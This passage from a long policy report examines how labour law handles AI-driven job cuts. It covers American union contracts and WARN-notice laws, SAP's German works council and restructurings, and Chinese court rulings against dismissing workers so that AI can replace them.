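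The dispute exposes a weakness in notice clauses, since a union can't complain about missing notice of a tool it doesn't know about. Nearly two months passed between the first information request and the charge. If the labour board agrees with the union, it can order the company to hand over the information but cannot impose a fine. A company that expects to lose may therefore still gain by delaying. UPTE had a similar problem when UC's Los Angeles campus failed to give notice of new IT positions. The fact-finder thought that a longer notice period would not have prevented that violation.

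Unions have enforced AI safeguards through arbitration in at least one case. Politico introduced AI reporting tools without following the safeguards in its journalists' contract. The journalists' union won in arbitration, and management dismantled the tools, Axios reports. By July 2026, the NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions. The Politico case is encouraging for unions, but it depended on the accuracy of published journalism and on specific safeguards in the contract. An arbitrator might find it harder to order the removal of a tool under a contract like ZeniMax's, which requires notice and bargaining over impacts but does not give the union a veto.

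### Speed, flexibility and competition

Employers argue that negotiating over each new tool would slow them down while their rivals move ahead. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1981, when it cited management's need for speed, flexibility and secrecy as a reason not to require bargaining over closing part of a business. The argument has become stronger in software because AI tools change within months, and most rivals have no union and can adopt a tool as soon as they buy it.

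The University of California has made the most direct case for flexibility. It told staff that UPTE had demanded a freeze on the number of full-time positions in the union's job titles, and that this would limit the university's ability to respond to changes in patient numbers and research grants. Such a limit is a real problem at an institution that depends on grants, since a laboratory that loses its funding cannot keep paying a programmer. The fact-finder also declined to recommend most of UPTE's layoff proposals, citing the university's right to manage its workforce.

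Unions reply that fast decisions about AI are often bad ones. Dan Russell, UPTE's president and an IT support analyst at Berkeley, says that cutting staff quickly with AI creates "a more vulnerable system" and that the management consultants who recommend it lack the workers' knowledge. Politico's inaccurate tools are an example of the risk he describes. UPTE also argues that strong unions reduce turnover, which keeps experienced staff who know how old systems work.

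This reply is more convincing on how employers should introduce AI than on how many people they should employ afterwards. Programmers can tell managers where a tool fails, but if it works, their expertise is no argument against cutting jobs. The employers' complaint about speed is also weak when applied to the existing contracts. ZeniMax can still make its own decisions as long as it gives notice and bargains over the impacts. A freeze on positions would constrain employers much more, but UPTE's summary of the final contract does not list one.

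### Workers whom the contracts do not reach

Most programmers have to rely on informal pressure, which has produced little. Bansal reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company collecting their computer activity to train AI. Meta responded by letting staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. More than 600 laid-off Oracle workers signed a joint letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, and nothing changed when the workers sent them.

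Union interest is growing, though from a very low base. Bansal quotes a member of the Alphabet Workers Union who says conversations about organising at Google have doubled in a year. Microsoft's neutrality framework removes one of the main obstacles to organising there, but few other large technology employers have agreed to anything similar. Unions in California have also sponsored state laws on AI and layoffs, which can cover non-union workplaces.

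Much wider coverage would not address the main form of displacement, since the evidence from payrolls and Copilot suggests that employers mostly reduce hiring. Suppose that AI lets ZeniMax test its games with 70 people instead of 100, and that 15% of its testers leave each year. If the company replaced none of them, it would have about 72 testers after two years. It would have to give notice of the new tools and bargain over their impacts if asked, but it would pay no severance.

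Strong contracts can also make it harder for newcomers to get hired. If an employer must offer its vacancies to people whose jobs it is cutting, fewer remain for graduates, and laid-off staff with rehiring rights come before outside applicants. UPTE says that UC lays people off in order of seniority, so recent recruits would be the first to go. These rules are fair to long-serving staff, but they shift more of the burden of job cuts onto beginners, who are already losing most from AI.

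A union can help beginners only by bargaining over how many people the employer hires. The freeze on positions that UPTE demanded would have come closest to doing this, because UC would have had to refill jobs when people left. A requirement to hire a certain number of trainees would be more direct. Either would cost the employer much more than notice or severance, and the future hires who would benefit cannot vote on the contract.

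## SAP and its works council in Germany

American unions have to win each protection in a contract, but in Germany the Works Constitution Act gives works councils rights over technology and layoffs. Employees elect these councils whether or not they belong to a union. SAP, based in Walldorf, Germany, makes software that many large companies use for accounting, purchasing and personnel. It employs more than 110,000 people worldwide and has had a works council since 2006. It finished one large restructuring in 2025 and is now preparing another.

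### What the Works Constitution Act allows

Staff can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, normally every four years. The council can sign works agreements, which bind the employer directly, but it cannot call a strike. If talks fail, the dispute can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair with the deciding vote. The board's ruling is binding on some subjects, but on others it can only make a proposal, which the employer can ignore.

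An employer that plans to use AI in its work processes must tell the works council early enough for the council's views to influence the plan, and must discuss the effects on staff with it. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must agree on the person and the fee. After these discussions, the employer can go ahead with its plan.

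**Consent** is a stronger right. The council must agree before the employer introduces a technical system designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. A coding assistant that logs who used it and how much suggested code they accepted would normally qualify. A labour court can order an employer to stop using a system introduced without consent. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the conciliation board sets them.

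If the New York Times had been a German employer, it would have needed its works council's agreement before using AI software that could monitor its engineers. But in January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data. A council can limit what a coding agent records about programmers, but it has no legal right to veto the agent on the grounds that the company will need fewer programmers. In practice, a council may offer quick consent in return for promises about jobs.

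Mass cuts require two negotiations. In the first, the employer and the works council try to agree on whether, when and how the cuts will happen. The employer must make a serious attempt, which can include going to the conciliation board, but the board cannot impose a settlement. An employer that skips this step owes compensation to the people it dismisses, and some regional labour courts will block dismissals until the talks end. The second negotiation produces a social plan, which sets severance pay and other help for those affected. The board can impose this plan, so the council can usually force the employer to pay something.

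| Right | Can it delay the employer? | Can it reshape the decision? | Can it stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and an AI expert | Briefly | Only by persuasion | No |
| Consent to systems that can monitor staff | Yes, until an agreement or a ruling | Yes, on data and its uses | Only if the board rejects the system |
| Settlement before mass cuts | Yes, often for months | Yes, if the employer agrees | No |
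| Social plan | Rarely | It raises the cost | No |

The law also protects individual employees. An employer must consult the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. If the employee sues, a court checks whether the job has gone and whether the company had another suitable vacancy. It also checks whether the company considered length of service, age, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. Courts rarely question the business decision behind the cut, so a company can dismiss programmers because AI does their work if it meets these requirements.

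### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, SAP announced a restructuring that would affect about 8,000 jobs, cost around €2 billion and increase investment in AI for businesses. It expected to make most of the job changes through voluntary departures and retraining, and to end the year with about as many staff as before, according to RTTNews' *SAP's Restructuring Plan To Affect About 8,000 Employees* (2024). The programme grew to between 9,000 and 10,000 jobs and cost about €3.1 billion. Around 3,500 people in Germany left with severance pay, as heise's *Like brushing your teeth* reports.

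The cost works out at more than €300,000 per post. TCS in India set aside about $21,000 for each person it released. Higher salaries explain part of the difference, but SAP also had to offer enough to make people want to leave. Severance in Germany commonly starts at half a month's pay for each year of service, so an engineer earning €8,000 a month would get €80,000 after 20 years at SAP.

SAP's headcount rose from 109,973 to 111,397 in 2025 because it hired for new roles while other employees left. Cornelißen (2026), in *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen*, cites heise's estimate that SAP has added about 15,000 jobs since the 2024 programme. SAP retrained some employees in the affected posts, but many of the new jobs went to new hires. The restructuring is therefore weak evidence of displacement across the company, though some occupations may have lost a lot of work.

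Voluntary programmes also change which workers leave. Early retirement attracts older staff, and heise's *Salary increases at SAP* reports that Eberhard Schick, then chair of the works council, complained of the gaps left by "many experienced colleagues". In the American payroll data, by contrast, employment in jobs exposed to AI held steady for experienced workers and fell for beginners.

The council had limited power over the pay round that followed these departures. Employee representatives asked for a rise of at least 5% but did not get it. They expected most staff to receive at least 0.72%. SAP has no collective pay agreement with a union, and a works council can negotiate how an employer distributes its pay budget but not the budget's size.

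### Cuts of 1–2% a year

In July 2025, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said the company would replace large rounds of job cuts with small regular ones, removing 1% or sometimes 2% of jobs in a year. He told dpa-AFX (*Kulturwandel*, 2025) that SAP would keep adding staff, but more slowly than its revenue grew. He saw room for savings in sales and in software development, where SAP was automating various tasks, and expected to need more people who work on AI and data.

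Schick called the plan a change of culture. SAP expected only voluntary departures, but he wanted it to spend the severance money on training existing staff, especially in AI. Training is one of the few areas where German law could have helped him. If an employer changes the work so that employees' skills no longer suffice, the council can demand training and take the demand to the conciliation board for a binding ruling. The employer still doesn't have to keep the jobs, and workers whose jobs disappear may gain little from this right.

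The plan started in September as "Project Mongoose". SAP said it would affect 1–2% of its global workforce in 2025, or up to about 2,200 people. Its European Works Council, which represents staff across countries and has rights only to information and consultation, warned of "long-term damage" in an internal email. The council's chair, Andreas Hahn, said the cuts seemed to serve short-term financial targets and that SAP could repeat them whenever it missed a target. The council also complained that managers had not clearly explained the scale of the savings or the sites affected. SAP did not tell heise which regions or departments would lose posts.

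Small yearly cuts can also weaken the German council's legal position, whatever SAP's reason for choosing them. Courts generally expect a workforce reduction to cover at least 5% of staff at a large workplace before the employer has a duty to negotiate a settlement. If the employer is making no other changes, the council can force a social plan only when the cut reaches 10%. Departures that the employer prompts through severance offers count towards these thresholds.

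These thresholds are high at SAP. The parent company, SAP SE, has a single works council for all of Germany, and IG Metall's *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt. Pro Mitbestimmung geht leer aus* (2026) lists seats that add up to 45. Under the Act's formula, a council of that size represents between 21,001 and 24,000 employees. The 10% threshold is therefore between about 2,100 and 2,400 people, and a 2% cut, which would affect at most 480, would fall below it.

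The council would have two counterarguments. Courts add together cuts that come from a single plan, so a decision to remove 2% a year for five years might count as one cut of 10%. A company must also negotiate when it introduces fundamentally new working methods, and the 10% threshold does not apply to cuts that are part of that change. SAP's use of AI to change how it develops software may qualify, but the council would have to show that the change is fundamental.

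### The 2026 works council election

In works council elections, German employees can vote for union members or independent candidates on competing lists. At SAP's election on 24 March 2026, the list backed by IG Metall, the large metalworkers' union that also organises software staff, came first with 24% of the vote and 11 seats. A list from ver.di, the services union, won five seats, and eight other lists shared the remaining 29.

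On 30 April, the new council elected Nathalie Boulay as chair, replacing Schick, who belonged to the IG Metall list. Boulay and her two deputies all came from non-union lists. Their lists hold 20 seats, and the two union lists hold 16. IG Metall complained that the council had rejected its proposal to share posts in proportion to the vote, and Schick said a united council could achieve more for staff on AI. According to IG Metall, Boulay's list dates from the founding of the council, when the list's organisers opposed having a council and wanted to limit union influence.

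IG Metall's account is partisan. Lists that neither union backed won nearly two-thirds of the seats in a free vote, which makes it hard to argue that the leadership has no mandate. But a works council cannot strike, so it relies on the law, its expertise and the employer's wish to avoid conflict. Unions can add lawyers, advisers and political pressure, and a council whose leaders keep unions at a distance may find it harder to get that help.

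### The October agreement

SAP's older job security agreement in Germany protects staff against compulsory redundancy until the end of 2026. In October, news outlets reported that the works council had negotiated a replacement lasting until 2028. The German business newspaper Handelsblatt described the new agreement as job protection, and Bloomberg later called it a job guarantee.

IG Metall disputes that description. On 1 October its Heidelberg branch said that the new framework contains no explicit ban on compulsory redundancies and mainly sets the level of severance pay. heise also rejects the claim that jobs are secure until the end of 2028. Cornelißen describes both versions and advises SAP staff not to rely on a guarantee.

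The union has a reason to criticise an agreement that its rivals on the council negotiated, but its claim is specific, and anyone with the text could easily disprove it if it were false. Press reports that call something a guarantee without quoting a clause are weaker evidence. The agreement most likely makes dismissals more expensive without ruling them out.

Both descriptions could fit the same document. German job-security agreements often require an employer to offer a threatened employee another post, pay for training and maintain the old salary for a time. A journalist could fairly call that job protection, and a union could fairly object that SAP may still dismiss someone once it has met these obligations. Compared with the clauses in the American contracts, such an agreement falls between a duty to negotiate and a job guarantee.

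A ban on redundancies is a voluntary promise, so it lapses when the agreement ends unless the parties agreed otherwise. If IG Metall is right, SAP could make compulsory redundancies in Germany from January 2027, though it would still have to consult the works council and meet the requirements of dismissal law.

### The plan for at least 10,000 cuts

By mid-2026, SAP's share price had fallen about 33% that year as investors worried that AI would reduce demand for its traditional software, according to The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI*. In July, SAP stopped almost all hiring and internal travel to help pay for AI.

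On 26 November, Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, or about 9% of its workforce. Managers had asked every department to find savings, focusing mainly on product development and sales. Dina (2026) notes in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom* that the executives responsible for both areas are leaving. The final number could change after talks with employee representatives. SAP would not say whether it planned any cuts.

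WirtschaftsWoche, a German business magazine, reported the next day that lists were already circulating and that some departments were to lose up to 20% of their posts. Its sources expected an announcement with the annual results in late January 2027, the same time of year that SAP announced its 2024 programme. SAP told the magazine that AI was changing its business rapidly but that it had not decided on further measures. All the details come from unnamed insiders, although an employee representative confirmed the timing.

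The new plan differs from the 2024 programme in two ways. Software development is a main target, according to Bloomberg's sources, and SAP may not refill the posts. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, told investors in November that headcount had risen slightly during the year and that he "would be really surprised" if that did not reverse. A lasting fall in headcount would be a stronger sign of displacement than anything in the 2024 programme, though SAP also needs the savings to pay for AI. SAP's shares fell the morning after the report, according to Euronews' *SAP prüft laut Medien KI-Umbau mit mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (2026), whereas Block's rose sharply after it announced its cuts.

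In early December, Klein said he could not guarantee employees that their current work would survive the advance of AI. The headline of *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026) describes this as a refusal to give a job guarantee, which goes further than his words, because an employee can lose their current tasks and stay at SAP in another role. Even so, if SAP had a firm ban on redundancies in Germany until 2028, Klein could easily have reassured his staff there by citing it.

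### Who gains from the German model

The German model mainly protects people who already have permanent jobs at SAP in Germany. In 2024, the company could not easily dismiss them, so it offered them money to leave, and those who wanted to stay could. An American programmer without a contract or a union has no comparable right to severance pay, and the employer does not have to consult a workers' body before choosing whom to dismiss.

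It is less clear that the protection pushes cuts abroad. The protection changed the way people left more than the number who left. Germany's 3,500 departures were about a third of the 10,000 posts, although the parent company there employs only about a fifth of SAP's staff. German staff left at a higher rate probably because generous offers and early retirement suited a workforce with long service.

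The next round of cuts could turn out differently. One of WirtschaftsWoche's sources said that the more people volunteer to leave in Germany, the fewer will have to go in the United States. For example, if SAP wanted to remove 3,000 posts across the two countries and 2,000 Germans accepted an offer, 1,000 Americans would lose their jobs. If only 1,200 Germans accepted, 1,800 Americans would, because SAP can dismiss American staff faster and more cheaply. German employees' right to refuse would then harm their American colleagues, who take no part in the negotiations. None of the reports gives a breakdown of the cuts by country.

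Consultation also takes time, which is American employers' objection to bargaining over AI tools. The 2024 programme took more than a year, while Meta's layoffs began four weeks after it told staff about them. In its public replies on the new plan, SAP stresses how quickly AI is changing its business, but it does not blame the works council or say how much time the talks take. By a rough estimate, the delay would cost SAP less than severance. If talks delayed 2,000 departures by six months and each employee cost €10,000 a month, SAP would pay an extra €120 million. Severance for those employees at the 2024 average would cost about €620 million. The estimate leaves out any business that SAP loses to faster rivals, which could matter more than either sum.

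SAP's experience offers little evidence on whether consulting staff leads to better decisions, as unions argue. In 2025, its European Works Council complained that managers had told it too little to judge the plan.

The model offers the least protection to people SAP has not yet hired. A works council can demand that the company advertise vacancies internally, and it can object to a particular hire on limited grounds, but it cannot make the company recruit anyone. The July freeze therefore needed no settlement or social plan. If 4% of SAP's 110,000 employees resigned or retired in a year and the company replaced none of them, it would shed 4,400 posts, nearly half of the reported target, without dismissals or severance payments.

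## The Hangzhou court ruling on replacing a worker with AI

In April 2026, a court in Hangzhou, an eastern Chinese city with many AI companies, published a ruling that a technology firm had broken the law by dismissing a man because AI could do his job more cheaply. Workers in China rely more on the compensation they can claim after a dismissal, whereas German law requires SAP to consult its works council before it dismisses anyone.

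### Zhou's dismissal

The worker, whom the court identified only as Zhou, joined the company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked that language models answered users accurately and filtered out illegal content and breaches of privacy, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. The job was closer to software testing than to programming.

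In early 2025, the company offered Zhou a lower-level operations job at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff. It offered him 311,695 yuan. He learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his checks, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains that Chinese workers must take a dispute to arbitration before they can go to court. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful and awarded Zhou just over 260,000 yuan. The company sued in Hangzhou's Yuhang District Court in August 2025. It lost there and again on appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. The Intermediate Court published the case on 28 April 2026, in a set of model cases timed for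 International Workers' Day.

The award was smaller than the company's original offer, although Zhou had gone to arbitration to get more. Press accounts do not explain the difference. The offer may have included other payments, or the company may have withdrawn it when he refused.

### Is adopting AI a "major change"?

An employer in China cannot dismiss someone without a ground listed in the Labour Contract Law, such as serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Article 40(3) allows dismissal when a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based makes the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer must then pay severance and give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay.

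The Intermediate Court rejected the company's case in four steps:

1. A major change in objective circumstances typically means an event such as a relocation or a merger.
2. The company dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. It was not closing a line of business, in operating difficulty or trying to reduce losses, so there was no such change.
3. The company had not shown that Zhou's contract had become impossible to perform.
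4. The other job paid 40% less, so it was not a reasonable offer.

The company therefore met none of the three conditions. A better offer would have helped with the last one, but would not have made the adoption of AI an objective change.

The second step rests on a view about who should bear the risk of new technology. Ding Ye, who heads the court division that handled the case, accepted that competition forces companies to use AI. But she said a company that dismisses people for this reason passes a normal business risk on to them, according to *AI代替人类员工?*, a Deutsche Welle report in Chinese (德闻, 2026). Since the company keeps the savings from AI, it should also pay for the disruption. The Hangzhou court judged the company's reason for the cut, which German courts rarely do.

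The weak point in the court's reasoning is the line between changes a company chooses and changes that happen to it. Companies choose to merge and often choose to relocate. A company that adopts AI because cheaper rivals are taking its customers may have less choice than one that moves its office. The reasoning also creates an odd incentive, because a company that automates only once it is losing money may have a stronger legal case than one that automates while it is profitable and can afford to retrain people.

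### The map data collector in Beijing

Arbitrators and courts in Beijing had already ruled the same way in the case of a worker named Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024, his employer switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department. It dismissed him at the end of the year under Article 40(3). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Liu won at arbitration, in court and on appeal. Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of ten model cases for the year.

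In April 2024, Beijing's High Court and arbitration commission defined a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when signing the contract and that makes the main terms impossible to carry out or makes continuing plainly unfair, for example because of excessive cost. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* lists natural disasters and relocations or shutdowns caused by changes in law or policy among the examples. The arbitrators held that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and should have expected technology to change. The company also lacked evidence that it had tried to agree on new terms with Liu.

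The argument about foresight is more convincing for Zhou than for Liu. Zhou took a job checking AI output in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his employer could easily have expected the models to improve. In 2009, no mapping company could have predicted that AI would replace manual collection 15 years later. The reasoning in the Beijing decision is sound only if employers must foresee technological change in general, without knowing which technology it will be. On that reading, almost no new technology could justify a dismissal under Article 40(3).

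### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service. A remainder of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one counts as half a year. The employer pays double for an unlawful dismissal. With monthly pay w and s credited years:

ordinary severance = w × s
compensation for unlawful dismissal = 2 × w × s

Suppose the company dismissed Zhou in June 2025, after two years and seven months, which counts as three years. The table compares him with a colleague on the same pay who has 15.5 credited years, about as many as Liu had. It does not apply the legal limits for high earners.

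| | 3 credited years | 15.5 credited years |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dismissal under Article 40(3), with a month's pay instead of notice | 100,000 yuan | 412,500 yuan |
| Unlawful dismissal | 150,000 yuan | 775,000 yuan |
| Difference | 50,000 yuan | 362,500 yuan |

An employer that loses in court pays two extra months' wages for the newer worker and 14.5 for the longer-serving one. The rule therefore protects long-serving staff the most and gives recent recruits little protection.

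Zhou's actual award was well above 150,000 yuan. The law bases severance on average pay over the previous twelve months, including bonuses, so the figure used may have been higher than his salary. Sixth Tone reports that the award also covered "related losses". If the whole award was doubled severance for three years, his average pay was about 43,000 yuan a month.

These sums make dismissal more expensive but do not prevent automation. If AI does Zhou's work at almost no cost, the company saves 25,000 yuan a month and recovers 150,000 yuan in six months, compared with four months for the cost of a lawful dismissal. The law lets a worker ask for the job back instead of compensation, but courts can refuse if the contract can no longer be performed, which is likely once a department has closed. Zhou received money, and the courts did not order the company to stop using AI.

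A case from Guangzhou, in southern China, also ended in a moderate payment. A technology company dismissed a graphic designer named Wei after AI took over his work. The company paid him 41,000 yuan, and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised the case in June 2026 but probably decided it earlier, because Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*, dates a very similar decision by the same court to 2024.

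### Lawful ways to cut the same jobs

In a separate statement, the Hangzhou court went further than it had in its reasoning on Zhou's case, saying that companies cannot unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress (Swezey, 2026, *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*). However, the law leaves employers several options.

Under Article 36, an employer and a worker can end a contract at any time by mutual agreement. An employer that proposes this owes ordinary severance, and in practice it may have to offer more. Rulings like Zhou's help workers negotiate, because a worker who could win double severance in court has a reason to reject a lower offer.

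Article 41 lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for mass layoffs, meaning cuts of at least 20 people or at least a tenth of the workforce. The company must first try changing contracts, explain its plan to the union or all the staff 30 days ahead, and report it to the labour authorities. It then owes only ordinary severance. A company that follows this procedure can therefore legally replace 50 testers with AI, even though replacing just one may break the law.

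Large cuts have continued since the ruling. In *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, a 32-year-old data developer in finance said his department planned to dismiss half its staff in the second half of the year because AI had learned most of the work. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human programmers. Whether such cuts are lawful depends mostly on the procedure the employer follows, which Zhou's case did not test.

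Many Chinese employees start on fixed-term contracts, and an employer can let the first one expire and pay ordinary severance. The employer must pay salary for the remaining months but avoids the doubled severance owed for unlawful dismissal. For a worker with three credited years, waiting is cheaper if the contract has less than three months left, or longer if the worker still does useful work. After two fixed-term contracts, workers can generally insist on a permanent one, so employers can use this option mostly with newer staff.

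An employer can also leave vacancies unfilled, as many American firms have, and owe nothing. Michigan Public reports that nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 in China could not find a job in June 2026. A sluggish economy explains much of that, but the rulings do not help these job seekers.

These rules also do not cover freelancers, because the doubled compensation applies to employment contracts. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in his industry had fallen by more than half over several years. For now, he has extra work helping to train an AI translation model.

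### How far other courts will follow

Unlike American or English courts, Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's decisions. The Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*). Judges elsewhere can read Article 40(3) differently, though the agreement between the courts in Beijing, Guangzhou and Hangzhou makes this less likely. The government has also publicised all three decisions, and lower courts have reason to take that as a signal of what it wants.

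Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to ask whether circumstances really changed, whether the company negotiated fairly without a large pay cut, and whether it offered training or another job. She told a New York Times reporter that people are now "far more willing" to sue, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, 62% more than in 2024, but that was before the ruling, and most of the cases probably had nothing to do with AI.

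Enforcement is a bigger problem than the wording of the law. Guang Li, an employment lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is in some respects more protective than German law. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce Chinese law rigorously. Workers also have to bring claims themselves while looking for a new job. Zhou is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old for an applicant.

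The ruling could also make AI layoffs harder to count. Blaming AI can now double the severance a Chinese company owes for an individual dismissal, so managers have a reason to cite poor performance or falling sales instead. Zhou's employer gave restructuring as its official reason even before the ruling. In the United States, by contrast, a company that blames AI for job cuts may please investors, as Block did.

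### Government measures in 2026

The Chinese government wants companies to adopt AI quickly but also wants to avoid the unemployment this might cause. Its "AI Plus" initiative promotes the technology across the economy. The share of Chinese industrial companies that reported using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan and Fu cite.

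In early 2026 the labour ministry promised a system to monitor AI's effect on employment and warn of problems early. In its annual work report, the government called for better measures to support employment as AI develops, and the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 calls for officials to consider AI when they assess how major policies and projects affect jobs. Delegates to the national legislature proposed stronger measures. Wang reports that Ma Yide wanted companies to file an employment impact report before replacing workers on a large scale. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of a technology company, suggested unemployment insurance specifically for people displaced by AI.

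On 10 October, Li Zhong, a vice-minister of human resources, announced a broader initiative, according to *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on 23 October with 18 tasks, ranging from new AI occupations to better social insurance for people in flexible work, as described in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The most relevant to displacement are about how companies introduce AI:

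- **Pace.** AI should go first to dangerous jobs and industries that are short of workers, and more cautiously to industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).
- **Buffer period.** The government encourages companies to warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other jobs. The full text, which Yicai published in Chinese, does not set a length for this period.
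- **Risk assessment.** When officials review certain AI projects that need market-access approval and could cause large job losses, they must also assess the risk to employment. For other projects, they assess the risk as local conditions allow.

The guidelines do not amend the Labour Contract Law, so the rules on dismissal and severance stay the same. Because the buffer period is voluntary, a company has little reason to offer one if its competitors do not. Article 41 already requires 30 days' warning of a mass layoff, so a buffer would most help workers dismissed individually.

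At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, promised a basic social safety net and closer monitoring of AI's effect on jobs, Yicai reported. Risk assessment could do the most for people who have not yet been hired, because officials reviewing a project can ask how many jobs it will leave unfilled, whereas a court can act only after a company has dismissed someone.

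## Laws that make employers report AI layoffs

Chinese courts can examine why a company dismissed someone, but most American employers can lay people off without giving a reason. Legislators who want to know how many jobs AI eliminates therefore have to require employers to report it. Since 2025, states have added a question about AI to the WARN notice, which large employers must already file before a mass layoff.

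### Which layoffs need a notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. Workers who don't get the notice can sue for back pay. The notice gives them time to find or train for another job, but it doesn't let anyone stop the layoff. Federal law does not require the notice to mention AI.

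Many large layoffs fall outside the Act. According to *SB 951* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, a layoff counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 500 people at a site within 30 days, or at least 50 who make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff. A firm could therefore dismiss 300 of the 1,000 people in an office without having to give notice under the Act.

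Some states have stricter versions of the federal WARN Act. California's law covers sites with 75 or more employees and requires notice of any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, whatever share of the staff they are. New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, but only for layoffs that affect at least 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's staff. New Jersey also requires employers to pay severance.

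### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labour department to collect more data from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed notices under New York's WARN Act in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (3 December 2026) still gave the count as zero, but described it as the figure for the year after the change, so it may not include the most recent notices.

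Some of those answers are probably accurate. Employers cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, sales of the business and relocation, and AI need not have played a part in any of these. But it is surprising that no company ticked the box. Employers nationwide attributed nearly 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If employers had attributed 5% of New York's notices to AI, about eight companies would have ticked the box. The expected number is lower if a few very large companies account for most of the national cuts.

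Employers have little reason to tick the box. The department added the question without changing the state's WARN Act, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The National Law Review notes that they may also be unsure what counts as automation and whether it has to be the only cause of the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will accomplish little without clear guidance. Ticking it also carries some legal risk. A union could use the answer to demand bargaining over AI's effects, and older workers could cite it in a discrimination suit if the cuts fell mostly on them.

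### Connecticut's statutory question

Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, requires employers that file WARN notices to say whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change. It also requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. The state's new AI laws took effect on 1 October, according to *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026).

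Connecticut employers must now say whether layoffs are connected to AI, but they still have to decide what "connected" means. The state uses the federal thresholds for layoff notices, so the rule covers only layoffs that are large relative to the site. Two months of notices from a small state are too few to show whether a legal duty leads more employers to report AI layoffs than New York's checkbox did.

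### How California's bill shrank

California's SB 951 was much stronger when it was introduced than when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote the bill, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The table follows its main provisions through the legislature, using the committee's analysis, the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), and the law firm Ogletree's account of the early bill.

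| Provision | Early version, spring 2026 | Version of 22 June | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, as for other mass layoffs |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days, at a site with 75 or more |
| Role of AI | Whole or primary cause | Whole cause | Whole or substantial cause |
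| Right to bid for the employer's other openings | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Notice when AI ends hiring for a job | Yes | Yes | No, but the state must study the subject |

The June version also required employers to say whether they offered retraining for other jobs in the company, and it barred them from dismissing affected workers without good cause during the notice period. It covered independent contractors and public employers, which California's WARN Act does not.

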